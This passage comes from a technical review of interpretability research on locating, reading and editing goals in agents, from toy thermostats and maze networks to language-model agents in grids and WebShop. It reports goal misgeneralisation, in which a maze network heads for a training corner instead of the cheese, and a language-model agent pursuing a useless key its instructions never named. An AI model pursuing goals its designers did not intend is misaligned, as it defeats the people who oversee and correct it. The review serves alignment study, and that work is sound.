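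The goal is harder to edit if the network reuses its search. When the search plans the red crate's route at one moment and the blue crate's at the next, its input is usually a subgoal. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth therefore suggests replacing only the goal of the "outermost call", the request that sets off all the others. A researcher would have to find both the search and whatever issues that request.

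One commenter argued that a learned system can't search through many plans. It may have 10¹⁵ calculations available for a problem with 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, so it might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of the intelligence would be in whatever suggested them. If a crane program considers only ten plans and all of them end with the crates in the painted bays, a new scoring rule can't send the crates anywhere else. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle be used for any aim but whose rules for judging positions help only with winning. To keep as many pawns as possible instead, the engine would have to learn new rules.

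Wentworth accepts that a system may lack a retargetable search, but suggests that such a system might not be very dangerous. His suggestion depends on dangerous abilities requiring this kind of search, which nobody has established. The Sokoban network plans well, but it spreads value over a map of routes and apparently has no single scoring rule to replace.

Retargeting the search was still the last step of Wentworth's strategy in *The Plan* (2025), which describes the main bottleneck as understanding how minds form abstract concepts. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI system might have no matching concept to connect to its search. The tools are also a long way off. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems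 where it can measure progress on test tasks. Retargeting needs the kind of detailed understanding that the team no longer makes its main aim, though this doesn't show that retargeting would fail.

### The target in a thermostat

Another line of research starts from a weaker assumption. An agent has to distinguish actions that lead to its target from those that don't, so something inside it must carry information about the target. Researchers call this "internal target information". The information need not be in one place, and the agent need not use search.

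A thermostat is the simplest example. Suppose a tiny network receives the room temperature T and has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 20 − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − 20)

The network turns on the heating if h₁ is at least as large as h₂, and the air conditioning otherwise. At 17 degrees, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the heating comes on. At 23 degrees, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

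The target is in the two constants, +20 and −20. Changing them to +22 and −22 would raise the target to 22 degrees. But if a researcher found and changed only the first, the units would be equal at 21 degrees, so the target would move only half as far as intended.

Reading the target can be harder than changing it. Suppose we double the weights and constants feeding into the hidden units and halve the weights coming out. The thermostat behaves as before, but its constants are now +40 and −40. The number 20 is now present only as the ratio of a constant to a weight.

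A researcher could also leave the constants alone and subtract 2 from the temperature reading before it enters the network. The room would settle at 22 degrees, just as if the target had changed, although the edit affected only the network's information about the room. Changing the behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the researcher has found the goal.

In a network that plans, the target may be in a formula instead of a constant. Suppose a maze program predicts where each plan would take a mouse, then scores the result by

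value = −(|mouse's column − star's column| + |mouse's row − star's row|)

The value reaches its maximum of 0 when the mouse is on the star. A researcher who had isolated this function could search for the inputs with the highest value and see what they have in common, even though no single number represents "reach the star". Replacing the star's coordinates with a red gem's would send the mouse to the gem. The hard part in a real network would be recognising which of its many calculations is the value function.

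### Finding the operator's goal

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) avoids this difficulty by assuming that engineers write the search by hand. The agent has a world model, trained only to make predictions, and a separate search that picks the actions whose predicted results score highest. Engineers therefore know where the goal goes, but they still have to decide what it should be. The paper proposes inferring the goal of the person operating the agent from what the world model has learned about that person, then giving that goal to the search.

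A candidate goal is more plausible if it is simple to describe and if the operator achieves it much better than chance. In a basic form,

plausibility = 2^(−bits needed to describe the goal) × 2^(intelligence)

where intelligence is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance that a random policy would do at least as well.

Suppose a person operates the crane and brings the three crates home in the best possible way, with 2, 5 and 9 moves. The goal "each crate in its own bay as soon as possible" takes about 20 bits to describe, enough to pick out three squares from 100. With 13 options at each of 16 steps, a random policy would do as well less than once in 2⁴⁷ attempts, so the goal's plausibility is at least 2²⁷. A rival explanation is that the person wanted to make those exact 16 moves. This gives a higher intelligence, 59, and would win if complicated goals weren't penalized, but it also takes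 59 bits to describe, so its plausibility is only 1.

The same formula could pick out the wrong agent. A chess program has a simpler goal than a person and may pursue it more effectively, so the method needs a reliable way to recognise the operator. It also has to replace the operator's policy with a random one while leaving the rest of the predicted world unchanged. That would be much easier with a factored world model that stored the operator separately. According to the post, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify such parts in a neural network. The post ends with doubts about the hand-written search, since advanced systems may instead learn their search within a single network, where researchers would again have to find it.

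### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers can also test how well a goal predicts what an agent does, without examining the network's internals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time.

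The method compares the mouse with imaginary mice that all want the cheese but differ in how reliably they go for it. Each imaginary mouse chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, and β sets the reliability. A β of 0.69 fits best, because that mouse also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average log-probability of the real mouse's choices under this model, minus their log-probability under a coin flip:

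MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's position predicts the behaviour of both equally well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

If the goal is unknown, researchers can use the method to try many utility functions and keep the best score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on optimal agents in a small grid world with a target region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the agents' scores for their true goal fell, because more ways of moving would have satisfied it. The search gave higher scores than the true goal did because it could select a narrower goal that rewarded only the nearest target squares, where the agents always went. It can therefore identify a different goal from the one the agent's behaviour was designed to meet.

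The method also does not reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. An agent that wants a result next week will therefore also look as if it wants whatever must happen tomorrow to produce that result.

The score depends on the agent's policy and its environment, so two crane programs that always make the same moves get the same score. The score also applies only to the situations tested. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one unusual first move takes them into different parts of the environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that mistaken beliefs are another difficulty. A mouse with a wrong map might walk to an empty corner because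 it wants cheese.

Researchers can learn more by changing the environment than by passively observing. Abel and Ho describe a test in which psychologists let rats learn the way to water in a maze, then move the water. A rat that keeps going to the old place is probably following a habit, while one that stops may have a goal.

The language researchers use to describe goals also affects which goals they can find. Abel and Ho recall a theorem that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current step. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, and its task is to turn the same way in both. Turning left or right earns a or b in one room, and c or d in the other. The two acceptable policies earn a + c and b + d, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. A method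 that searched only for such rewards would miss this goal, even though one sentence is enough to describe it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, whether it uses behaviour or internals. A mouse that approaches cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Experimenters can rule out some of these by offering other food, but they will always leave finer distinctions untested. This is a good reason to treat any claim about a goal as a comparison with specific alternatives, but a weaker reason to give up measuring. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful.

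They also object to looking for a goal inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, as the two versions of the thermostat do. Part of a goal may also depend on the outside world. For example, a mouse might search only for something yellow, and reach cheese because cheese is the only yellow thing in its maze.

To test whether a network's internals reveal its goal, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted points into groups, and the classifiers received only raw weights, so the result gives little evidence about what researchers could learn by watching and changing an agent's activations as it acts.

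### Cheese in a maze

In an early experiment of that kind, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that guides a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

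Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using only three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of cases. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. That looks more like attraction to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes, because walls affect the length of a route but not the straight-line distance.

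The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This fits the behaviour well, but a single scoring rule that gave points for both cheese and the corner, with fewer points for distant cheese, could produce a similar pattern. To tell which explanation is right, they would need to know how the network combines its attractions to the cheese and the corner.

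About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, though they also carry something else.

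The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner, and sometimes the mouse ignored it, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability, per step, that the mouse would follow the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers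 didn't find. As with the thermostat's two constants, changing some copies of the information only partly changed the behaviour.

Another experiment supports the idea that the network has partly separate mechanisms for seeking cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues measured the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference while the network was running made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They used a similar method to strengthen its attraction to the corner. When they made both changes together, both effects appeared. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner, so each edit changed the strength of a goal in only one direction.

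Another possibility is that the edits changed what the network perceived rather than its goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Similarly, activating a cheese channel at an empty square may just make the network act as if cheese were there, like the thermostat with an altered temperature reading. On this view, researchers can change the network's record of where the cheese is, but the tendency to go there is fixed in later weights. The experiment shows that researchers can redirect the mouse to some other locations, but not that they could make it pursue something other than cheese.

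Probes on maze networks of the same design leave this question open. The cheese's location was easier to read from the middle and later layers of a network that sought cheese than from the same layers of a network that sought the corner. The location of an irrelevant red gem was about as hard to read as in an untrained network. So the network seems to keep the information it needs to choose actions. But that information includes the mouse's own location, which the probes could also read and which isn't a goal. Probes like these can narrow down where to look for a goal, but they can't distinguish it from other information the network needs.

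### Coloured keys and an open world

Researchers can also study agents that can pursue different goals in the same world. One experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. The agent received nearly 1 point for picking up a purple key and 0.1 for any other key. After a short period of training, the rewards changed so that the blue key was worth the most, and they kept alternating this way.

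At first the agent needed more than one period to learn either task. Later, about 480 small updates to its weights were enough to switch it from one colour to the other, and by the end of each period its average score was usually between 0.9 and 0.95. The pattern appeared with all ten random starting points, though in some runs performance dropped for a while and then recovered.

The quick switching suggests that the two tasks share most of their machinery, such as the parts for avoiding the obstacle and reaching a key. The part that changes could be a slot for the preferred colour. It could equally be two sets of colour-specific reactions, with training strengthening one and weakening the other. If the agent could be edited to collect yellow keys, which it had never learned to prefer, that would be good evidence for a slot. The researcher planned to try this but had not yet looked for the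 goal inside the network, so the results fit both explanations.

A more demanding experiment used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. The researcher trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several possible goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes given only the agent's observation and inventory. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions also did not make the agent pursue other goals.

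This is evidence that the agent doesn't store a goal in its activations in a simple, readable form, but the test could easily have missed one. In Craftax, what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the sensible next goal obvious, which leaves little for a probe to add. The agent might also store its goal in a form that a linear probe can't read, or divide its task into different goals from the ones on the researcher's list.

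Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on narrower tasks, such as gathering coal or hunting cows, then transferred some of the changed weights back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

The researcher interprets these results as goal-specific reflexes. In this view, the original agent already reacts to coal when it sees some, and the new weights strengthen that reaction without any long-term plan. The weights could instead belong to a process that estimates how useful each action is for getting coal, which would make them closer to a local goal. The agent could succeed at the task either way, so a version of the test with the rats would help, for example by blocking the usual way to the coal and seeing whether the agent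 finds another.

Neither explanation requires a single slot that can hold any goal. The transfer shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but it doesn't show that the original agent kept its goal in those weights. The weights for gathering coal also came from an agent already trained to gather coal, so this method can't give the agent a goal that no copy of it has learned to pursue.

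## What do goal and value readings show in language-model agents?

The maze mouse and the Craftax agent acquired their goals in training, but a language-model agent usually receives its goal in the prompt, along with a description of the situation. Researchers can read from its activations roughly where the goal is, and even which action would bring the agent closest to it, yet the agent often takes a different action. This may partly be due to how language models keep track of several things at once, because they hold much information that they use for some purposes and not for others.

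### Tying properties to the right object

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, a language model has to connect Thailand with Bob and not with Alice. Researchers call this entity binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do it by adding matching tags to the words that belong together:

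activations at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name tag 2

activations at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 2

When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags in a 30-billion-parameter model. Without a swap, the model was right about the first person 99% of the time and about the second 100% of the time. When they swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy fell to 0% and 3%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same kind made almost no difference. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) makes a similar swap at the word used to ask the question, and tests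 it on names that weren't used to estimate the tags.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, traced the tags to the order in which things appear in the prompt. Order alone works badly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that when a list had 20 groups of items, order accounted for only about 20% of a model's answers about the middle of the list. The model also searched the list for the name in the question and followed a direct pointer to the answer. The researchers found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

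The same kind of tagging can track what different characters believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If asked what Carla believes is in the cup, a model should answer "coffee". Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, then copies the marks for the character and the container to the word for the drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model first arrives at "second drink", then looks back to retrieve "coffee".

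Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the end of one prompt, in which Carla came first and had tea, into another, in which the first drink was beer. When they copied from layers 34 to 52 of a 70-billion-parameter model, the model answered "beer", the right answer to neither prompt. The activations must have carried "first drink" instead of "tea". When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea".

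### No running record

In most of these tests, a fact stays true once the prompt has stated it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, instead used prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed and moved, and end with a question about one box.

Linear probes were trained on the activations at the last word before the answer. Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the prompt, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model apparently gathers the contents of one box when it needs them, and does not have a complete record of all seven boxes at that point. A full record could be spread over earlier words, but Tang and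 colleagues also failed to find the boxes' updated contents at the phrases describing the changes.

The way models handle removal is even less like a record for each box. When a prompt contains an instruction to remove an object, the model marks the object as removed, whichever box the instruction names. This works as long as there is only one of each object and each instruction names the box that holds it. If the hat is in box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from box 0, the model may wrongly omit the hat from the contents of box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this kind of error in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark corrected 66% and 59% of these errors, respectively.

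Language models store state per entity only in a limited sense. They store facts separately, near the words that stated them, as in a factored representation. But they don't seem to keep one record per object and update it, the way the small transformers did with their beliefs about hidden processes. One reason may be that ordinary text rarely requires a reader to know the contents of all the boxes at once.

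A model can still answer well without keeping a running record. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that larger models are better at following people and objects through stories, and that models, like people, become less accurate as the situation gets more complex.

### Information that only some questions reach

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether one word can hold information about two characters. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B prompts such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." At the words about Bob, their probes could read both Bob's trait and Alice's, in two largely unrelated sets of directions.

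They then gave the model a list in which Alice was funny and nobody was tall, and asked whether anyone was tall. The correct answer was no. When they copied in the activations for Alice's sentence from a list in which she was tall, the model shifted towards yes. Copying the activations for Bob's sentence from that same list had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from them.

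The model uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's words only for questions that relate the two characters. The copy affected the model's answer when the question was who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. A probe would decode "Alice is tall" whether or not the model used the copy to answer.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, applies probes to a language model that has to reach a goal on a grid. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. At each step it receives a complete text map of the grid, with letters marking its position and the goal, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasons briefly in writing and then names one of four directions. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7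 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

The researchers trained probes to read the type of every square from the activations just before the model began to reason. A small neural-network probe got about 70% of the squares right, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe got 39.1%. Depending on the grid's size, the neural-network probe labelled the goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases and the agent's own square in 72% to 100%, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same labels. When it had to choose one square for the goal and one for the agent, it missed by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it read the walls much less clearly.

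They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because consecutive moves are often in the same direction. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period, so by the end of its reasoning the model's activations contain more information about the next move and less about the surroundings.

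Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map to find out how many poor moves came from a wrong map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of these matches must be coincidences. Where there are few walls, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so nearly half of all moves would be right on a map with the goal in a random place. In mazes without loops, where only one direction is ever right, the match rate was 37.4%. Conversely, between 61% and 100% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on its size and walls. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (87% compared with 82.5%). The errors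 in the map therefore come partly from the model and partly from the probe, and the 57.9% figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the agent would pursue an object it had no use for. In one set of grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the agent always collected the key and reached the goal. In another set, which had a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its poor moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

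The model's attraction to the key is the study's most interesting result for goal detection. The prompt gave the goal's position, so a probe that finds that position mainly shows that the model has read the prompt. The instructions didn't tell the model to seek the key, and its attraction to the key appeared only in its behaviour. The probes couldn't have revealed this attraction because they were trained on grids without keys.

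The researchers intervened on the map by copying activations between pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that the best moves differed. Changing a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, even at the words where the probes had worked. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the words that describe the grid or just before the answer. The model probably has the same information in many layers, so when only one layer is changed, the others still determine the move.

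### Values that the agent does not follow

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested whether a model's activations show how good each available action is, and whether the model then takes the best one. They used GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The first task was a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent sees only the four neighbouring squares, while the prompt keeps a list of everything it has seen so far. For each move, Luo and colleagues defined the value as

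value of a move = −(shortest known distance to the goal after the move)

with unseen squares treated as free. If going right leaves the agent two steps from the goal and going up leaves it four steps away, the values are −2 and −4. The agents were poor at this task. They reached the goal on 13% to 58% of the maps, and between 33% and 81% of their attempts included a loop in which they went back and forth between the same actions.

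The second task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits an instruction and buys it. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it by letting the model continue from each click 40 times and averaging the final rewards.

In both tasks, linear probes could decode which action was better. The table compares the probes' answers with the model's choices in the same situations.

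| Task | Probe right, choice wrong | Choice right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2% to 58.3% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| WebShop | 39.8% to 43.9% | 8.3% to 12.7% |

Anyone who expected the agent to act on the values in the grid would have been wrong in a third to more than half of all situations.

The WebShop figures are harder to interpret. The models chose the better product only about half the time, and they were choosing between products they often clicked on anyway. The values were estimated from 40 runs, so some of the wrong choices may be between products that are almost equally good. But the probe ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, so the differences can't all be noise.

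### Pushing the choice towards the better action

To test whether the values drive the choice, Luo and colleagues first shifted the activations along the probe's directions. The effects were small and inconsistent across layers. Probe directions also had weak effects in the Sokoban network.

They then tried another method, which they call Natural Value Transport. For the grid, they made pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. They recorded how the activations differed and how the four decoded values differed, and fitted a matrix B to many such pairs:

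change in activations ≈ B × change in values

To make the model favour a different move, they multiplied B by the change in values they wanted and added the result to the activations. For WebShop, they fitted B to differences between pairs of products. These edits moved the model's preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a version of B that scrambled the match between values and activations had the same consistent effect.

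Finally, they ran the agents with the probe choosing which action to favour and the edit pushing the model towards it.

| Model | Success in the grid | Average reward in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Performance improved in all six cases, but the grid results come from 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain amounts to six maps. The system also replaced moves into known walls with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for part of the improvement. The edits increased the values' influence on the agents' actions but did not make the values determine them, since the probe was almost always right in the grid and an agent that simply followed it would probably have done much better than 30% or even 68%.

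### Why the probe and the choice disagree

The probe may compute some of the information itself instead of reading it from the agent's activations. This is a real concern for the map in Arghal and colleagues' study, where a neural-network probe recovered far more than a linear probe could. They argue that their plan decoder was not solving the grids itself, because a four-layer version did no better than a two-layer one. But they trained it on only 3,000 routes, so the larger decoder could have failed to improve for lack of data.

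Luo and colleagues' linear probes can't search for a route, but they can combine simpler clues. The same activations hold the observed map almost perfectly, with 96% to 98% of the squares readable, and on such a small grid the direction of the goal and the nearest walls may be enough to rank most moves. The researchers counter that the probe also worked when a wall forced a detour, where straight-line distance gives the wrong answer. Another linear probe could read the distance to the goal from every square, including those affected by detours. But straight-line distance ignores walls, so beating it doesn't rule out a probe that combines the goal's direction with nearby walls. A stricter test would train the same probe on the map itself, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, and measure how much the model's activations add.

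Alternatively, the model may have separate modules for evaluating and choosing actions. The results are compatible with this, but nobody has identified either module in these models. The readable values and the later, more influential directions could equally belong to one process spread over many layers.

Poor arbitration seems the most natural explanation, with the value of each action being one influence on the choice and others, such as an association between keys and progress, often outweighing it. The chess network that found a winning sacrifice and then played a quieter move behaved similarly. The success of the edits also fits, since they would strengthen one influence relative to the rest. However, the edits may have changed the model's map instead. They came from prompts in which a square was free or blocked, so adding them could make the model act as if a wall were in front of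 it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt in this way may affect more than the values.

Both studies read GPT-OSS-20B's activations before the model wrote out its reasoning, so an error in the reasoning could change the model's choice after the probe had found the right answer.

None of these explanations would make the value readout a readout of the agent's goal. The researchers defined the values in terms of the target in the prompt. A model that had worked out the distances to everything on its map would pass the same test whether or not it was trying to reach that target. It would help to train a second probe on the distance to something irrelevant, such as the useless key. If those distances were just as easy to read, the probe would be measuring the model's knowledge of the map. If they became easier to read just before the agent went to collect the key, the probe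 would have found something more like a goal. The same problem affects proposals to retarget an agent's search, which need a representation that the agent's choices depend on.

Both grids also have a single target, and only the agent moves, so they can't show whether a language model handling several objects would plan for each separately.

### How far the results extend to larger models

The models with readable maps and values have 7 to 32 billion parameters, are openly available, and are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their failures may not carry over to those systems. Bogdan and Lindsey tested a range of models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which tie two people to one word in different ways. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger open models often made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading commercial models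 from late 2025, mostly got them right. The researchers couldn't look inside those two models, which may have a better way of storing two relationships at one word or may spread them over several words.

Model size also made a difference in the box experiments. When an object was taken out of one box and later put into another, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1%. But a larger model isn't always a better agent. On the full set of WebShop tasks, Qwen2.5-32B earned an average reward of 0.293 and the 7B version earned 0.509, partly because the larger model often kept browsing without buying anything.

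The binding mechanisms have the best support in larger models, because Prakash and colleagues' experiments included a model with 405 billion parameters. For agents in grids, the evidence from a stronger model is only behavioural. Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.1-Thinking grids in which most squares were hidden until the agent came near. The model needlessly retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with its current position. This behaviour resembles the looping in Luo and colleagues' smaller agents, but without access to the activations, nobody can tell whether the model represented the better move internally and failed to use it.

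## What changes for goal detection if planning is split into parts?

The researchers chose a single target for the language-model agents in grids. An agent that handles several objects might store one goal for the whole situation, a separate goal for each object, or only many small preferences that produce a goal once something resolves their conflicts. Small pieces are easier to read and edit than one large goal, but researchers can't easily tell whether they have found them all. They will also miss some goals entirely if they examine one object at a time.

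### Three crane programs with the same behaviour

Suppose three crane programs all bring the red, blue and green crates to their painted bays in the best order.

One program has a single planner with one stored goal. It simulates complete arrangements of the crates and scores them with a rule that contains all three bays. A researcher could train a probe to read the score of the arrangement the program is simulating. Changing red's bay in the rule would send red to the new bay and might also change the order of the deliveries, because the same rule scores every plan. A search could miss this goal if the network stores copies of the rule in several places, like the two constants in the thermostat. If the program is moving blue out of red's way, a researcher might also mistake blue's temporary square for its final target.

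Another program has a planner for each crate. Each planner stores its crate's bay and a penalty, which is the number of points the program loses per step while the crate is elsewhere. The crane goes to the crate with the highest penalty divided by distance in squares, which is the best order if the crates don't block each other. With red, blue and green at distances of 2, 5 and 9 and equal penalties of 1, the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.11. Probes could read each bay and penalty separately, and changing red's bay would not affect where the other crates go.

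Editing a penalty has less predictable effects. Raising green's penalty from 1 to 2 increases green's score to 0.22 and puts it ahead of blue. Raising the penalty to 4 changes no moves from this starting position, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it isn't part of the goal, but at 5 green goes first. A search could also miss a fourth planner for a yellow crate that never appears in the tests. Each planner's aim doesn't necessarily predict what the whole agent will do. The agent at the three corridors never moved, even though each of its modules favoured moving.

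The last program has no planner for any crate. Each square of the floor holds a preference about which way a crate there should go, much like the path channels in the Sokoban network, and an arbitration rule picks the crate to move. A probe at one square would read "east", and reversing that preference would affect only crates that reach the square. The program has no list of bays, so a researcher would have to follow the preferences from square to square to find out where they lead. The arbitration rule makes green always go last, so the preferences alone wouldn't show this. A researcher could also find a strong preference that always loses to others, just as the language models' activations contained the values of better moves that the models didn't make.

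### Two objects and two rooms

Suppose an agent controls two objects, each of which can be in room A or room B. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the objects are in the same room and 0 otherwise.

| | Second object in A | Second object in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First object in A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First object in B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the second object is equally likely to be in either room, both rooms are worth 0.5 to the first object, and the same is true the other way round. Readings taken one object at a time would therefore suggest that the agent doesn't care where anything is. We can see why by writing x = 1 if the first object is in room A and x = −1 if it is in room B, and defining y in the same way for the second object. Then

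reward = ½ + ½xy

The formula has no term for x or y alone, so the goal depends entirely on their interaction. The two objects' locations together determine the reward, but knowing only one of them gives no information about it. *Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building readable world models, calls information "synergistic" when several variables carry it only in combination.

If the data are uneven, the same readings can show a preference the agent doesn't have. Suppose the second object is in room A in 80% of the recordings. The first object then earns an average of 0.8 in room A and 0.2 in room B, so the agent seems to prefer room A. If the second object were usually in room B instead, the same agent would seem to prefer room B.

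A researcher has to vary the locations of both objects to find the real goal. Moving the first object from B to A gains 1 when the second is in A and loses 1 when it is in B. The difference between these effects is 1 − (−1) = 2, whereas it would be 0 for any goal that is a sum of per-object terms. The researcher could change the network's record of the second object's location and check whether the agent's preferred room for the first object also changes.

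A single planner can store this goal as a rule that the two objects share a room. Two planners that each average over the other object's location can't represent it, and neither has a reason to move anything. Local preferences can represent it if each planner prefers its object to be in the room where the other object is. If the objects start apart, the arbitration rule determines whether these preferences bring them together. They swap rooms forever if both move at once, but they are together after one move if only one can move per step.

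Testing pairs is practical for a moderate number of objects. Twenty objects form 190 pairs with four arrangements each, or 760 cases to compare. But these tests would also miss some goals. If the agent wanted an odd number of objects in room A, every pair would look irrelevant when averaged over the other objects. Twenty objects form over a million possible groups, too many to test without some idea of which ones matter.

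### Recovering goals from the way people walk

Some goals divide into separate parts, which researchers can then recover from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works out which rewards would explain an agent's actions. A modular version assumes the total reward is a sum of rewards from separate tasks, or modules.

Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, tested this idea on a simulated person who walks along a pavement while following the path, approaching targets and avoiding obstacles. Their model is

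value of a step = w₁ × path value + w₂ × target value + w₃ × obstacle value

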